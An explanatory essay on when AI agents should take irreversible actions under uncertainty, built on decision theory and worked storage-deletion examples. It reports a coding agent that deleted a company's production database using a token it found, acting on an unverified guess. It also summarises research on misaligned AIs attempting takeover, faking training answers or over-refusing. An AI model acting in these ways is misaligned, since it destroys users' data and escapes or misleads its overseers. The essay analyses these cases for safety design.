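# Decision thresholds for AI agents that make many irreversible choices with uncertain probabilities

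## The threshold for a single irreversible decision

A decision threshold is the probability of success above which a risky action is a better choice than a safe one. The idea comes from decision theory, and doctors, lenders and designers of pattern-recognition machines have used it for decades to decide whether to act on an uncertain judgement. It now also matters for AI agents, which are programs in which a language model plans a task and carries it out by running commands, editing files and calling outside services. Some of these actions do lasting damage if the model has misjudged the situation, and an agent may take thousands of actions without anyone checking each one.

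On 24 April 2026 an agent of this kind, the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs bookings for car rental firms. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) reports that the agent was working in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, and hit a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of persistent storage, at PocketOS's infrastructure provider, Railway. It found an access token with full authority over Railway's programming interface (API) in an unrelated file, and the deletion took nine seconds. The volume had the same name in staging and in production.

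Jeremy Crane, the founder of PocketOS, then asked the agent why it had done this. According to ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe*, it replied that it had guessed the deletion "would be scoped to staging only" and had not verified the guess. A model's explanation of its own conduct, given afterwards on request, is weak evidence of what caused that conduct. But the reply does describe the structure of the choice, which offered a small benefit if the guess was right and risked very large harm if it was wrong.

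About thirty hours later the loss still looked permanent. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, wrote that three months of reservations and all new customer signups were gone. The same call had deleted the backups on the volume, and the newest copy he could use was three months old. He spent a day rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the data came from offsite disaster backups, which Railway keeps even for customers who haven't set up backups. Until that week, deletions through Railway's API were immediate and permanent, while deletions on the web dashboard could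 be undone for 48 hours. Railway has since made API deletions reversible for 48 hours too.

### Deriving the rule from the payoffs

Suppose an agent must clear out storage volumes that look unused. Deleting a volume nobody needs gains G = 10, in whatever unit the owner cares about, and deleting one somebody needs loses L = 990. The agent can also move the volume to a cheap archive, which costs about as much as it saves, so s = 0.

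In this example, deletion is the *aggressive action*, which gains G if it succeeds and causes an irreversible loss L if it fails. Archiving is the *safe alternative*, which has a known payoff s and causes no irreversible loss. Deletion succeeds if nobody needs the volume. The *success probability* p is the probability that the aggressive action succeeds, and q = 1 − p is its failure probability.

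The expected payoff of deleting is pG − (1 − p)L, so deleting beats archiving when

pG − (1 − p)L > s.

The left side equals p(G + L) − L. Moving L to the right and dividing by G + L gives p > p*, where

p* = (s + L) / (G + L).

This p* is the *action threshold*. For the storage example it is 990/1,000 = 0.99. If archiving has some value of its own, say s = 2 because old data occasionally turns out to be useful, the threshold rises to 992/1,000 = 0.992. This small rise cuts the failure probability the agent can accept, (G − s)/(G + L), by a fifth, from 1% to 0.8%.

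| Success probability p | Expected payoff of deleting | Better choice if s = 0 | Better choice if s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −490 | archive | archive |
| 0.95 | −40 | archive | archive |
| 0.991 | 1 | delete | archive |
| 0.995 | 5 | delete | delete |
| 0.999 | 9 | delete | delete |

An agent that is right 95% of the time still loses 40 per deletion on average. The formula also assumes that s lies between −L and G. If archiving were as good as a successful deletion, no probability would justify deleting, and if archiving were worse than a failed deletion, the agent should always delete.

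Much of the literature writes the same threshold in terms of two errors. A false positive here means acting when the action fails. Compared with archiving, it costs s + L: the payoff that archiving would have brought, plus the loss. A false negative means holding back when the action would have succeeded, and it costs G − s. The threshold is the false-positive cost divided by the sum of the two error costs:

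(s + L) / [(s + L) + (G − s)] = (s + L) / (G + L).

The s cancels in the denominator, so the two forms agree. With s = 2, the error costs are 992 and 8, and the threshold is 0.992. Someone who forgets that archiving would have earned 2 will use 990 and 10 instead, get a threshold of 0.99, and delete a little too readily.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, warns about this kind of mistake and recommends measuring every payoff from one fixed baseline, the agent's position before the decision. His example is a cost table that circulated with a German credit dataset: 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 for either correct decision. Refusing a loan produces the same cash flow whoever the applicant is, so the two entries for refusal should be equal. The bank's assets differ by 8 between a group with one customer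 for each of the four outcomes and a group of four customers who all repay, but the difference calculated from the table is only 6. The table still gives the right threshold for a single loan (5/6, the same as the cash flows give), because it correctly records how much each error costs relative to the better choice. The error appears only when the entries are added up over many customers.

In another of Elkan's examples, the payoff of the safe alternative depends on the facts. A bank that approves a card transaction of x dollars earns 2% of x if the transaction is legitimate and loses x if it is fraudulent. Refusing a legitimate transaction costs the bank 20 dollars because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one gains it 20. A false positive (approving a fraud) therefore costs x + 20 dollars, and a false negative (refusing a legitimate transaction) costs 0.02x + 20. For a purchase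 of 100 dollars, the bank should approve when the probability of legitimacy exceeds 0.85. At 1,000 dollars the threshold is 0.96, so the bank can be right to refuse a large transaction that is very probably legitimate.

### Where the rule comes from

The one-decision rule has several origins and often goes by different names in different fields. Chow (1957) studied machines that read printed characters, and assigned weights to errors, correct readings and rejections, in which the machine declines to name a character. His 1970 reject rule is the version machine learning still uses. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) states it with a loss of 1 for an error, 0 for a correct answer and c for a rejection, where c is below one half. The classifier should name the most probable class only if its probability exceeds 1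 − c, and otherwise reject. In the symbols used here, G = 0, L = 1 and s = −c, so the formula for p* gives 1 − c. The storage example with s = 0 corresponds to c = 0.01. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) still uses Chow's rule as its standard of optimal rejection.

Charoenphakdee and colleagues also point out that if c = 0.2, a classifier only has to determine whether the probability is above 0.8. Whether it is 0.88 or 0.96 makes no difference to the decision. An agent therefore doesn't need accurate probabilities everywhere, only estimates accurate enough to tell which side of p* the probability is on. This helps the storage agent less than it might seem, because deletion makes sense only within a range one percentage point wide.

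In medicine, the rule goes back to Pauker and Kassirer. Their model has a single threshold when no diagnostic test is available. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) derives this threshold from the utilities of four outcomes: treated or untreated, with or without the disease. The benefit B is the utility treatment adds for a patient who has the disease, and the harm H is the utility it removes for a patient who doesn't. The doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H). Treatment corresponds to the aggressive action, which succeeds if the disease is present. Setting B = G − s and H = L + s turns the threshold into p*, and the storage numbers again give 1/(1 + 10/990) = 0.99. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) adds a test that carries some risk of its own, which produces two thresholds. The doctor withholds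 treatment below the lower one, treats without testing above the upper one, and tests first between them, much as an agent might check or ask before deleting.

Elkan treats the general two-class case and explains what it implies for machine learning. Multiplying all the costs by a positive constant, or adding the same amount to each, changes no decision. For a choice between two options, the payoffs therefore affect the decision only through one number, the threshold. In the storage example, the threshold is odds of 99 to 1. Elkan also points out that standard learning methods aim at accuracy and so implicitly use a threshold of 0.5. He advises training the classifier on the data as they are, then computing the decision separately from its probability estimates and the costs. This separation is just as useful for an agent. An agent that deletes whatever is "probably unused" has in effect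 chosen a threshold of 0.5, and each deletion at that probability loses 490 on average.

### Degrees of irreversibility

So far L has stood for a loss that nothing can repair, but real actions vary in how far they can be undone. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts the actions of language-model agents into four classes on this basis. The paper is about users who change their instructions halfway through a task, but how hard an action is to undo matters in the same way when the action was a mistake.

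| Class | Definition | Examples | Cost of undoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | leaves the outside world unchanged | reading a file, querying a database | none |
| Reversible | has an exact inverse | setting and unsetting a flag | that of the inverse, typically small |
| Compensable | has no exact inverse, but a further action makes the result acceptable | sending a correction after an email, cancelling a ticket for a fee | always above zero |
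| Irreversible | has no compensation, or only one at a prohibitive cost | a settled payment, deleting unique data without a backup | no full repair |

*Revisable by Design* calls harmless actions idempotent and defines them verbally as actions that leave the world as it was. Its formal condition reads like the usual programming definition, that doing an operation twice has the same effect as doing it once. Deleting a volume would meet that condition, so the verbal definition is the one that determines which actions are harmless.

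The border between the last two classes depends on the resources a repair would take, because an action counts as irreversible if its repair would take too many. One can therefore use the loss after the best available repair as L, without deciding whether the action is "really" irreversible. When s is below G, p* rises with L, so anything that reduces the resources needed for repair lowers the threshold.

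The class depends as much on the tools around the action as on the action itself. On 13 April 2026, eleven days before the PocketOS incident, another Railway customer lost a volume through the same API command. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee replied that such a deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery window applied only to deletions made on the dashboard. The same deletion therefore had a different value of L depending on whether it was made through the API or the dashboard. Zhai and colleagues argue that a better planner or model cannot make it easier to undo what an agent has already done, and that only changing the tools can, for instance by making actions reversible by default. Railway's change to its API is one such change.

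An undo window does not bring L down to zero. As a reply from Railway's support bot in *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* explains, the data survive the 48 hours but the volume is frozen until an administrator opens a restoration link sent by email. Let D be the cost of the interruption and r the probability that somebody notices the mistake and restores the volume in time. The loss that belongs in the formula is then

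L′ = rD + (1 − r)L.

With made-up values of D = 40 and r = 0.9, L′ = 36 + 99 = 135, and for s = 0 the threshold drops from 0.99 to 135/145, or about 0.93. The agent can now accept a failure probability of nearly 7%, up from 1%. If people notice only half of the mistakes in time, L′ is 515 and the threshold rises back to 0.98, so most of the benefit depends on somebody noticing. Forty-eight hours is long enough for a live booking system, whose users complain within minutes (Crane's phone filled with messages almost at once), but it helps very little with a volume that someone opens once a year.

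The undo window also applies only when a volume is deleted. In the thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer had erased tables with a command inside the database and asked for the kind of recovery PocketOS had received. The reply called these "two very different scenarios", because Railway's safeguards respond to volume deletions. An agent that lowers L because of the undo window should lower it only for volume deletions, not for commands like this one.

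Djulbegovic and colleagues show that the clinical threshold is wrong when the same outcome enters both the probability and the utilities, as happens when doctors define a disease by the event that the treatment should prevent. With an undo window, the equivalent mistake is to count a repaired deletion as a success when estimating p, and then also lower L because deletions can be repaired. Either adjustment works alone, as long as the harm from the interruption is still included. Together, they count the repair twice and make the threshold too low.

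### What the rule takes for granted

The formula needs values for G, L and s, and at PocketOS nobody had a good value for L. Crane did not know that a token made for managing web domains could delete volumes. Thirty hours after the deletion, by his account, Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible. L has to reflect the chances of repair as far as anyone could know them beforehand, and Railway's own staff had been describing such deletions as permanent, so the eventual rescue doesn't make the deletion a reasonable gamble. If the true loss in the storage example is 9,900 instead of 990, the threshold rises to 0.999 and the acceptable failure rate falls from 1% to about 0.1%. L also depends on how the person who bears the loss values it. Djulbegovic and colleagues weight the harms of treatment by how the individual patient values them. Similarly, an owner who weighs losses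 twice as heavily as the agent's designer did would want a threshold of about 0.995 instead of 0.99.

The rule also assumes that p is correct. Dalitz notes that Chow took all the probabilities as known beforehand. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probabilities contain errors. If the storage agent puts p at 0.995 for a group of volumes of which only 97% are unused, it expects to gain 5 per deletion but loses 20 on average. Elkan found a partial remedy for one simple type of classifier, which ranks cases well but tends to give probabilities too close to 0 or 1. The remedy is to keep the ranking and find the cut-off by experiment. Language models have their own difficulties, both in stating probabilities and in applying a threshold to them.

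Finally, the derivation ignores later decisions. G, L and s cover only the consequences of deleting or archiving this one volume. That is harmless if a wrong deletion loses 990 and the agent carries on as before. But if the owner responds by switching the agent off, the gains from later deletions are also lost, and L = 990 doesn't include them.

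## Many decisions whose gains and losses add up

Suppose instead that the owner keeps the agent running after a wrong deletion, that the other volumes are as likely to be unused as before, and that the payoffs of all the deletions add up. A *run* is the series of n decisions that one agent, or many copies of it, makes under one rule. Should an agent that will make a thousand deletions use a different action threshold from an agent that will make only one?

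If the aim is the highest expected total, it should not. Write Xᵢ for the payoff of decision i. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values:

E[X₁ + … + Xₙ] = E[X₁] + … + E[Xₙ].

Each choice affects only its own term, so the agent maximizes the total by maximizing each term. It does this by deleting a volume when p is above p* and archiving it otherwise. The threshold is 0.99 whether there is one volume or a million. If losing some volumes would be worse than losing others, each volume has its own threshold, which still doesn't depend on n.

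The equation holds even if the failures are correlated, because correlation affects only how widely the total varies around its mean. It does require that no decision changes the options or payoffs of later ones, so it doesn't apply when a failure ends the run or when gains compound. Where it does apply, extra caution loses money on average. An agent that raises its threshold to 0.999 because it has many decisions to make will archive volumes at p = 0.995 and give up an expected 5 on each, or 5,000 across a thousand volumes.

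### A thousand deletions at p = 0.995

The two possible payoffs of a deletion, 10 and −990, are 1,000 apart, so the standard deviation of a single deletion's payoff is 1,000 × √(0.995 × 0.005), or about 70.5. If failures are independent, the mean of the total payoff grows with the number of deletions, n, and its standard deviation grows with √n. For a thousand deletions, the total has a mean of 5,000 and a standard deviation of about 2,230.

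| Deletions | Mean total | Standard deviation | Chance of at least one wrong deletion | Chance of a net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 71 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 99 | 495 | 702 | 39% | 39% |
| 100 | 500 | 705 | 39% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 2,230 | 99.3% | 1.35% |
| 10,000 | 50,000 | 7,053 | almost 100% | under one in a billion |

In a run of a thousand deletions, the agent will destroy five needed volumes on average, and almost certainly at least one. These losses are expected when the rule works as intended, so a single wrong deletion is no evidence that the threshold was too low.

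The chance of a net loss first rises with the number of deletions and then falls, because longer runs can absorb more failures. With k failures in n deletions, the total is 10n − 1,000k, which is negative when k is greater than n/100. In a run of up to 99 deletions, one failure is enough for a net loss, so the chance of one climbs with each deletion, reaching 39% at 99. At 100 deletions, the 99 successes earn 990, which exactly offsets one failure. A net loss then takes two failures, and its chance drops to 9%. The chance climbs again to 26% at 199 deletions and drops to 8% at 200. The peaks get lower because the run can absorb one more failure for every hundred deletions, while the agent averages only one per two hundred. By 1,000 deletions, a net loss takes eleven failures, while the expected number is five.

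The risk of a net loss falls faster the further p is above the threshold. At p = 0.991, a deletion gains only 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 94, so even after 10,000 deletions there is about a 13% chance of a net loss. If the true success rate is only 0.985, repetition makes a net loss more likely, and a run of 1,000 deletions ends in one about 88% of the time.

### The dispute over large numbers

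Expected value doesn't reflect how widely outcomes vary, which many people care about. A risk-averse person will accept a lower average for less variation, for example by taking 100 pounds for certain over a 50% chance of 300. A risk-averse owner might well refuse to risk losing 990 for a gain of 10, even at p = 0.995.

According to the long-run argument for risk neutrality, this owner should change her mind if she will face the choice many times. Archiving a thousand volumes earns nothing, while deleting them earns 5,000 on average and has a more than 98% chance of doing at least as well as archiving. If she considered each deletion separately and refused it, she would almost certainly end up worse off overall.

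The economist Paul Samuelson attacked this reasoning in *Risk and Uncertainty: A Fallacy of Large Numbers* (1963). He had offered a colleague a bet on a coin toss that would either win him 200 dollars or lose him 100. The colleague refused the single bet but said he would take a hundred of them. Samuelson proved that if someone maximises expected utility and would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth the series could lead to, they must also refuse the series.

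The proof works backwards from the last of a thousand deletions. Whatever the first 999 have gained or lost, the owner would rather archive the last volume than delete it, so she prefers 999 deletions and one archived volume to a thousand deletions. The same reasoning applies to deletion number 999, and so on until she has archived everything. The long-run argument is wrong because it is based only on the chance of a loss, not its size. Going from one deletion to a thousand raises the standard deviation from 71 to 2,230 and the worst possible loss from 990 to 990,000.

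The utility function u(x) = 1 − e^(−αx) illustrates the effect, where x is wealth and a larger α means stronger aversion to risk. It has *constant absolute risk aversion* (CARA), which means that someone with this function makes the same choice about a gamble however rich she is. With α = 0.0013, an owner finds one deletion at p = 0.995 about as bad as losing 0.2 for certain, so she narrowly refuses it. These equivalent losses add up for independent gambles, so repetition doesn't make the gamble more attractive, and a thousand deletions are as bad to her as losing about 200 for certain.

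The colleague could also become consistent by accepting the single bet, since Samuelson's result does not show which of his two answers is the mistake. Matthew Rabin's *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory: A Calibration Theorem* (2000) gives him a reason to accept it. Suppose someone refuses an even chance of losing 100 dollars or gaining 110, at every level of wealth. The 110 dollars above her present wealth must then be worth no more to her than the 100 below it. Because each extra dollar is worth less to her than the one before, the highest of these 210 dollars is worth at most 10/11 as much as the lowest. The value of a dollar therefore falls by at least an eleventh with every 210 dollars she gains. Once she is 21,000 dollars richer, another dollar is worth less than a ten-thousandth of what it was at the start. Rabin showed that such a person must also refuse an even chance of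 losing 1,000 dollars or gaining any sum, however large.

The owner with α = 0.0013 has the same problem. She would refuse any coin toss on which she could lose more than about 533, however large the prize. If 990 is trivial to her company, this is absurd, and she should be nearly risk neutral about each deletion. If 990 is a large part of the company's wealth, refusing such bets may be sensible. Rabin concluded that expected-utility theory explains aversion to small gambles badly, and that people's dislike of losses as such explains it better. For setting p*, the useful comparison is between L and the total wealth of whoever bears the loss.

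### The moral proxy problem

Samuelson's colleague was one person who gave different answers for a single gamble and a series of them. With AI agents, one party may face the single gamble and another the whole series, and Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, argues that both answers may then be reasonable. An artificial agent that bears no moral responsibility of its own decides on behalf of people, but it is often unclear which people. Thoma calls this the moral proxy problem. The agent could stand in for a *low-level agent*, the person who would otherwise have made the individual decision, such as the user, or for a *high-level agent*, such as a designer or regulator, who controls the behavior of many artificial agents.

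Thoma argues that the distinction matters in practice when choices involve risk but don't affect each other, because the right answer in one case may not be right across a thousand like it. Where the choices of many agents do affect each other, the distinction may matter less, since users may themselves want a common setting. Drivers, for example, might prefer that all self-driving cars be considerate.

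Thoma's main example is a rescue centre that can send its only team to one of two accidents. At Accident 1 the team will certainly save one person. At Accident 2 it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. The expected numbers saved are 1 and 1.5, so a risk-neutral centre chooses Accident 2. Thoma thinks that many people would choose Accident 1, and that this is neither irrational nor immoral. Risk aversion about money is usually explained by each extra pound being worth less than the last, but here the third life is worth as much as the first. She calls risk aversion without such diminishing value *pure* risk aversion. The standard method of building artificial agents excludes it, because designers specify what the agent should achieve and then train the agent to maximise the expected amount of it.

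Now a designer must settle a hundred such choices at once. Always choosing Accident 1 saves exactly 100 people. Always choosing Accident 2 saves 150 on average, and Thoma says the chance of saving fewer than 100 is below 0.5% (it is about 0.04%). She argues that insisting on the safe option at this scale is unreasonably risk averse.

In her other example, a self-driving car approaches a stumbling pedestrian. Staying in lane has a 0.3% chance of killing one person, and changing lanes has a 0.1% chance of killing two. Many people would stay in lane to rule out two deaths. Over 100,000 such situations, staying in lane would kill about 300 people and changing lanes about 200. The chance that changing lanes would kill more than 250 is about 0.7%.

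These results depend on the risky option having a large advantage in expected value. Thoma also considers a rescue centre where the chance of saving three people is only 34%, to show that it is natural to prefer the certain rescue. The expected number saved is then 1.02, just above the one person saved by the certain rescue. Over a hundred choices, the risky policy saves fewer people than the safe one about 46% of the time, and that chance falls below 0.5% only after more than 30,000 choices. The aggregate argument is therefore weak unless there are many cases and the risky policy has a clear advantage. Similarly, deletions at p = 0.991 stay risky over far more cases than deletions at p = 0.995.

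Thoma finds serious drawbacks on both sides. If users are responsible for what their agents do, it seems unfair to hold them to choices that make sense only in the aggregate. Reasonable people also disagree about risk, which is a reason to let each user decide how much risk to take. When the designer doesn't know a user's attitude to risk, Thoma suggests that one attractive principle is to adopt the most risk-averse of the reasonable attitudes. But a population of agents built this way will almost certainly produce worse results overall, and the designer would have to knowingly disregard that.

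The high-level answer avoids those worse results, but it moves control over difficult choices to companies and governments, and leaves users with decisions they would not have made. Thoma notes in a shorter essay that before artificial agents, often nobody faced the compound choice. She leaves open which answer is right and thinks it may vary with the context. But she insists that somebody must choose one perspective for each design decision, because appealing to "shared responsibility" doesn't settle whether the agent should be risk averse.

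In the storage example, the low-level agent might be a customer with one doubtful volume, and the high-level agent might be the company whose software serves a thousand such customers. At p = 0.995, the customer may reasonably prefer to archive the volume, while the company has reason to delete such volumes.

### When copies fail together, or different people lose

Thoma assumes that the cases are independent and sets aside how the risk is distributed among people. The aggregate argument needs further justification on both points.

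Suppose the thousand copies all rely on the same belief about which volumes are unused, and there is a 0.5% chance that it is wrong for all of them. The expected total is still 5,000, but the company now either gains 10,000 or loses 990,000. The chance of a net loss is lower than with independent failures (0.5% against 1.35%), so that chance alone is a poor measure of risk. Because the company now faces one large gamble, it can't rely on gains and losses averaging out, and it has the same reason to be risk averse as a single customer, with a thousand times as much at stake.

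Even when failures are independent, the company's total gain of 5,000 comes from about 995 customers gaining 10 each and about five losing 990 each. The customers who lose their data get no benefit from the others' savings.

Insurance can fix this in some cases. If every customer pays 5 into a fund and the fund pays 1,000 to each one who loses a volume, everyone ends up with 5, and even a very risk-averse customer prefers that to archiving. The fund breaks even on average, though it needs reserves for bad runs. The designer's and the customer's perspectives then lead to the same threshold. But this works only if money can make up for the loss, which is doubtful for unique records and impossible for lives.

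The rescue centre's risk-neutral policy, always going to Accident 2, needs a different justification. Someone equally likely to be any of the four people the team could save has a 37.5% chance of rescue under that policy, and a 25% chance if the team always goes to Accident 1. People who don't know where they will be therefore have a reason to favour the risk-neutral policy, but the reason is much weaker for people who do know. For example, if the storage agent errs mostly on volumes that their owners open once a year, those owners bear most of the losses while everyone else gets the savings.

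### Letting users choose an attitude to risk

Developers can choose something between a fixed rule for everyone and an exact copy of each user's preferences. Rethink Priorities' *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Hayley Clatterbuck, Clinton Castro and Arvo Muñoz Morán, 2024), a set of three papers funded by OpenAI, describes two models. In the *proxy model*, an agent represents its user and should reproduce that user's attitude to risk. In the *off-the-shelf tool model*, developers offer a menu of agents whose attitudes to risk they have set or tightly limited, and the user picks one.

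The proxy model is close to Thoma's low-level answer and has the same appeal, since people tend to approve of actions that fit their own attitude to risk. However, it is difficult to find out what that attitude is. Rethink Priorities considers imitating users' choices, describing their preferences in a prompt, and building a model of those preferences from data. All three need evidence of how the user handles risk, and some ways of collecting it are much more reliable than others. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* predicts that matching users to ready-made risk classes may work better than learning alone.

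A reckless agent can also expose its developer to legal, reputational and moral liability, even if the user asked for recklessness. The developer might therefore offer customers a menu of thresholds with a fixed minimum, such as 0.99, 0.995 and 0.999 for storage. Customers can choose a threshold without describing their utility functions, but this leaves open who should bear the losses when many of them choose the lowest one and their agents fail at the same time.

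### Agents that are risk averse about their own resources

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, recommends training AIs to be risk averse about the money, computing power and other resources under their own control. This is meant to protect against a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend and might try to seize power. If such an AI is risk neutral about resources and thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe, it would cooperate only if offered more than half the universe.

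A risk-averse AI would be far cheaper to pay. Forethought uses a CARA utility function with α = 0.01 per dollar. Utility under this function can never exceed 1, so a 50% chance of unlimited wealth is worth at most 0.5. A payment of $394 has a utility of about 0.98, so a 51% chance of receiving it is worth slightly more than 0.5, and the AI prefers that chance to the 50% chance of unlimited wealth. Spread over time, the payment comes to about ten cents a day.

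Forethought chose constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) partly because of Samuelson's result. Under many other kinds of risk aversion, an AI might reason that its choices will recur, or that thousands of copies face the same choice, and conclude that it and its copies should act risk neutrally. A CARA agent that rejects each of a set of independent gambles also rejects the whole set, so repetition or copying gives it no reason to abandon its caution. Trainers can also check a CARA agent's choices without knowing how much it already owns or expects to earn.

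Several objections concern the limits of the protection that risk aversion gives. An AI that is more confident of a successful takeover than of being paid will still rebel. Forethought accepts this and hopes that earlier, weaker AIs can be paid to help align later ones. Training can offer only small gambles, and nobody can safely test whether an AI stays risk-averse when it could gain control of the world. An AI that already has large ambitions might also fake the right answers during training. Forethought replies that risk aversion is simple and quick to learn, so an AI may acquire it before it can deceive its trainers this way, but admits that this is speculative.

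Other objections concern what such an AI would do if it remained in place. One that cares about human welfare might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly do great good, because it slightly raised the chance of a terrible outcome. Forethought considers this serious enough to advise against combining CARA with unrestricted welfare maximisation. Another argument for leaving AIs risk neutral is that they might attempt a takeover early, when they would probably fail, though they could succeed. A failed attempt would give people much stronger evidence of misalignment than an AI that quietly accepted a payment.

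Experiments so far have tested choices between hypothetical gambles. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote first-person descriptions of a risk-averse character and trained four open models, two Qwen and two Gemma, to behave as if they were always given those descriptions. All four became more risk averse. When the researchers changed the format of the questions, the best Qwen versions still made the CARA choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for versions trained on example answers. For the Gemma models, training on example answers worked as well or better. All four models also became more likely to prefer immediate rewards, an unintended effect.

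For an agent that deletes volumes, the main danger is that its risk aversion spreads from its own resources to its owner's. With α = 0.01 and payoffs in dollars, the threshold for deletion would rise from 0.99 to about 0.999995, and the agent would archive almost everything. Forethought proposes structuring the AI's payments so that it acts risk neutrally with other people's money, as banks and hedge funds try to do with traders' bonuses. But in the experiments by Dhoot and colleagues, the Gemma models' trained risk aversion carried over to money for a user, though more weakly than to some other resources. The larger Gemma model was also too cautious on every question designed to test whether it had learned the right degree of risk aversion. An owner who adopts such a model should therefore measure the threshold it applies to her data.

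## Failures that end the run and gains that compound

Suppose now that the owner switches the storage agent off after its first wrong deletion. A failure like this, which ends the run and forfeits the payoff of all later decisions, is a *terminal failure*. The expected payoff of those decisions if the run continues is the *continuation value* V.

The safe alternative now brings s + V. The aggressive action brings G + V if it succeeds and −L if it fails, so it is the better choice when

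p(G + V) − (1 − p)L > s + V.

Collecting the terms in p gives p(G + L + V) > s + L + V, and the action threshold becomes

p* = (s + L + V) / (G + L + V).

When V = 0, this is the rule for a single decision. Otherwise, V has the same effect as raising the loss from L to L + V. The highest failure probability the agent can accept is (G − s)/(G + L + V). As V grows, the possible loss rises but the possible gain stays the same, so this probability shrinks towards zero and the threshold approaches 1.

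If the storage agent has other work left worth V = 5,000 to the owner, its threshold is 5,990/6,000, or about 0.998. Deleting a volume at p = 0.995 still earns 5 on average, but it also carries a 0.5% chance of losing the 5,000, an expected loss of 25. The agent should do the other work first if it can. Once that work is finished, V is zero, the threshold returns to 0.99, and volumes with p between 0.99 and 0.998 are worth deleting.

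V has to measure what the owner loses, which may differ from the value of the agent's future work. If the owner can install an equally good agent the next morning, V is only the cost of the replacement and the delay. If a company can't survive losing its data, V for that loss is everything the company would have earned, even if the agent keeps running.

### A hundred decisions, worked backwards

The continuation value depends on how the agent will choose later, so the calculation has to start from the end. Let V_k be the expected payoff of the best policy with k decisions left. Then V₀ = 0, and

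V_k = max{ s + V_{k−1}, p(G + V_{k−1}) − (1 − p)L }.

This is a Bellman equation, the standard tool for choices that affect later choices. Solving it from the last decision back to the first is called backward induction.

In an example run of 100 decisions, s = 1, G = 2, L = 0 and p = 0.9. A failure causes no direct loss but ends the run. For a single decision, the threshold is 0.5, and acting earns 1.8 on average, compared with 1 for playing safe. But over the whole run, an agent that acts every time succeeds about nine times on average before it fails and earns about 18 in total, while an agent that always plays safe earns 100.

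The best policy does slightly better than either. Acting beats playing safe when 1.8 + 0.9V > 1 + V, that is, when V is below 8.

| Decisions left, including this one | Continuation value V | Action threshold | Total if it plays safe now | Total if it acts now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.500 | 1.00 | 1.80 |
| 2 | 1.80 | 0.737 | 2.80 | 3.42 |
| 3 | 3.42 | 0.815 | 4.42 | 4.88 |
| 4 | 4.88 | 0.855 | 5.88 | 6.19 |
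| 5 | 6.19 | 0.878 | 7.19 | 7.37 |
| 6 | 7.37 | 0.893 | 8.37 | 8.43 |
| 7 | 8.43 | 0.904 | 9.43 | 9.39 |
| 100 | 101.43 | 0.990 | 102.43 | 93.09 |

The agent should play safe for 94 rounds and act in the last six, for an expected total of about 102.4. Under this policy, 47% of runs still end in a failure, but by then few rounds are left to lose. The best policy gains only 2.4 over always playing safe, whereas applying the one-decision rule throughout loses more than 80.

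Ending the run after a failure doesn't always change the best decision, though. Suppose the storage agent handles only volumes with p = 0.995, and archiving earns nothing. The Bellman equation then gives V_k = 1,000 × (1 − 0.995^k), which never reaches 1,000, so the threshold never reaches 0.995 and the agent should delete every time. Over a thousand volumes it earns about 993 on average, compared with 5,000 if mistakes didn't end the run. Archiving would only preserve the chance to take the same gamble later. Extra caution is worthwhile only if the agent has something better ahead, such as safe work or volumes that are more certainly unused.

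*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses one per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps but goes through a crowd, with a 1% chance on each trip that somebody destroys the robot. A safe detour takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip, and the detour earns 80.

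Baumann and colleagues use the robot to show how averages can mislead. The average per trip does mislead here, but the expected total over the whole run gives the right answer. In a thousand trips, the direct route through the crowd earns about 8,900 points on average and the detour earns 80,000. By backward induction, the robot should take the detour until eleven trips remain and then switch to the direct route.

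### Discounting

Many models multiply each later payoff by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every decision before it. This replaces V with γV in the formula for p*, which lowers the threshold. Discounting can represent impatience, or the chance that the run will end for some unrelated reason. If there is a 5% chance after each decision that the owner cancels the project, γ is 0.95.

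In a run with no fixed end and the same payoffs (s = 1, G = 2, L = 0), the threshold is p* = 1/(2 − γ). This follows from substituting V = 1/(1 − γ), the value of always playing safe, into the formula, since the agent is indifferent between acting and playing safe at the threshold. The threshold is 0.990 when γ = 0.99, 0.952 when γ = 0.95, and 0.833 when γ = 0.8. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time should therefore act only if γ is below 0.889, which means the run has more than an 11% chance of ending after any given decision.

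Designers of learning agents routinely include a discount factor. If the factor is lower than justified by the owner's impatience and the chance of cancellation, the agent will undervalue its future and take too many risks that could end the run.

### The end-of-run effect

When a run has a fixed end, the threshold falls as the end approaches, from 0.990 to 0.5 in the example. It falls that far only because L = 0. The storage agent's threshold can't fall below 0.99, because a wrong deletion loses 990 even on the last day. L must therefore include every harm that outlasts the run, or the agent will take too much risk in its last decisions.

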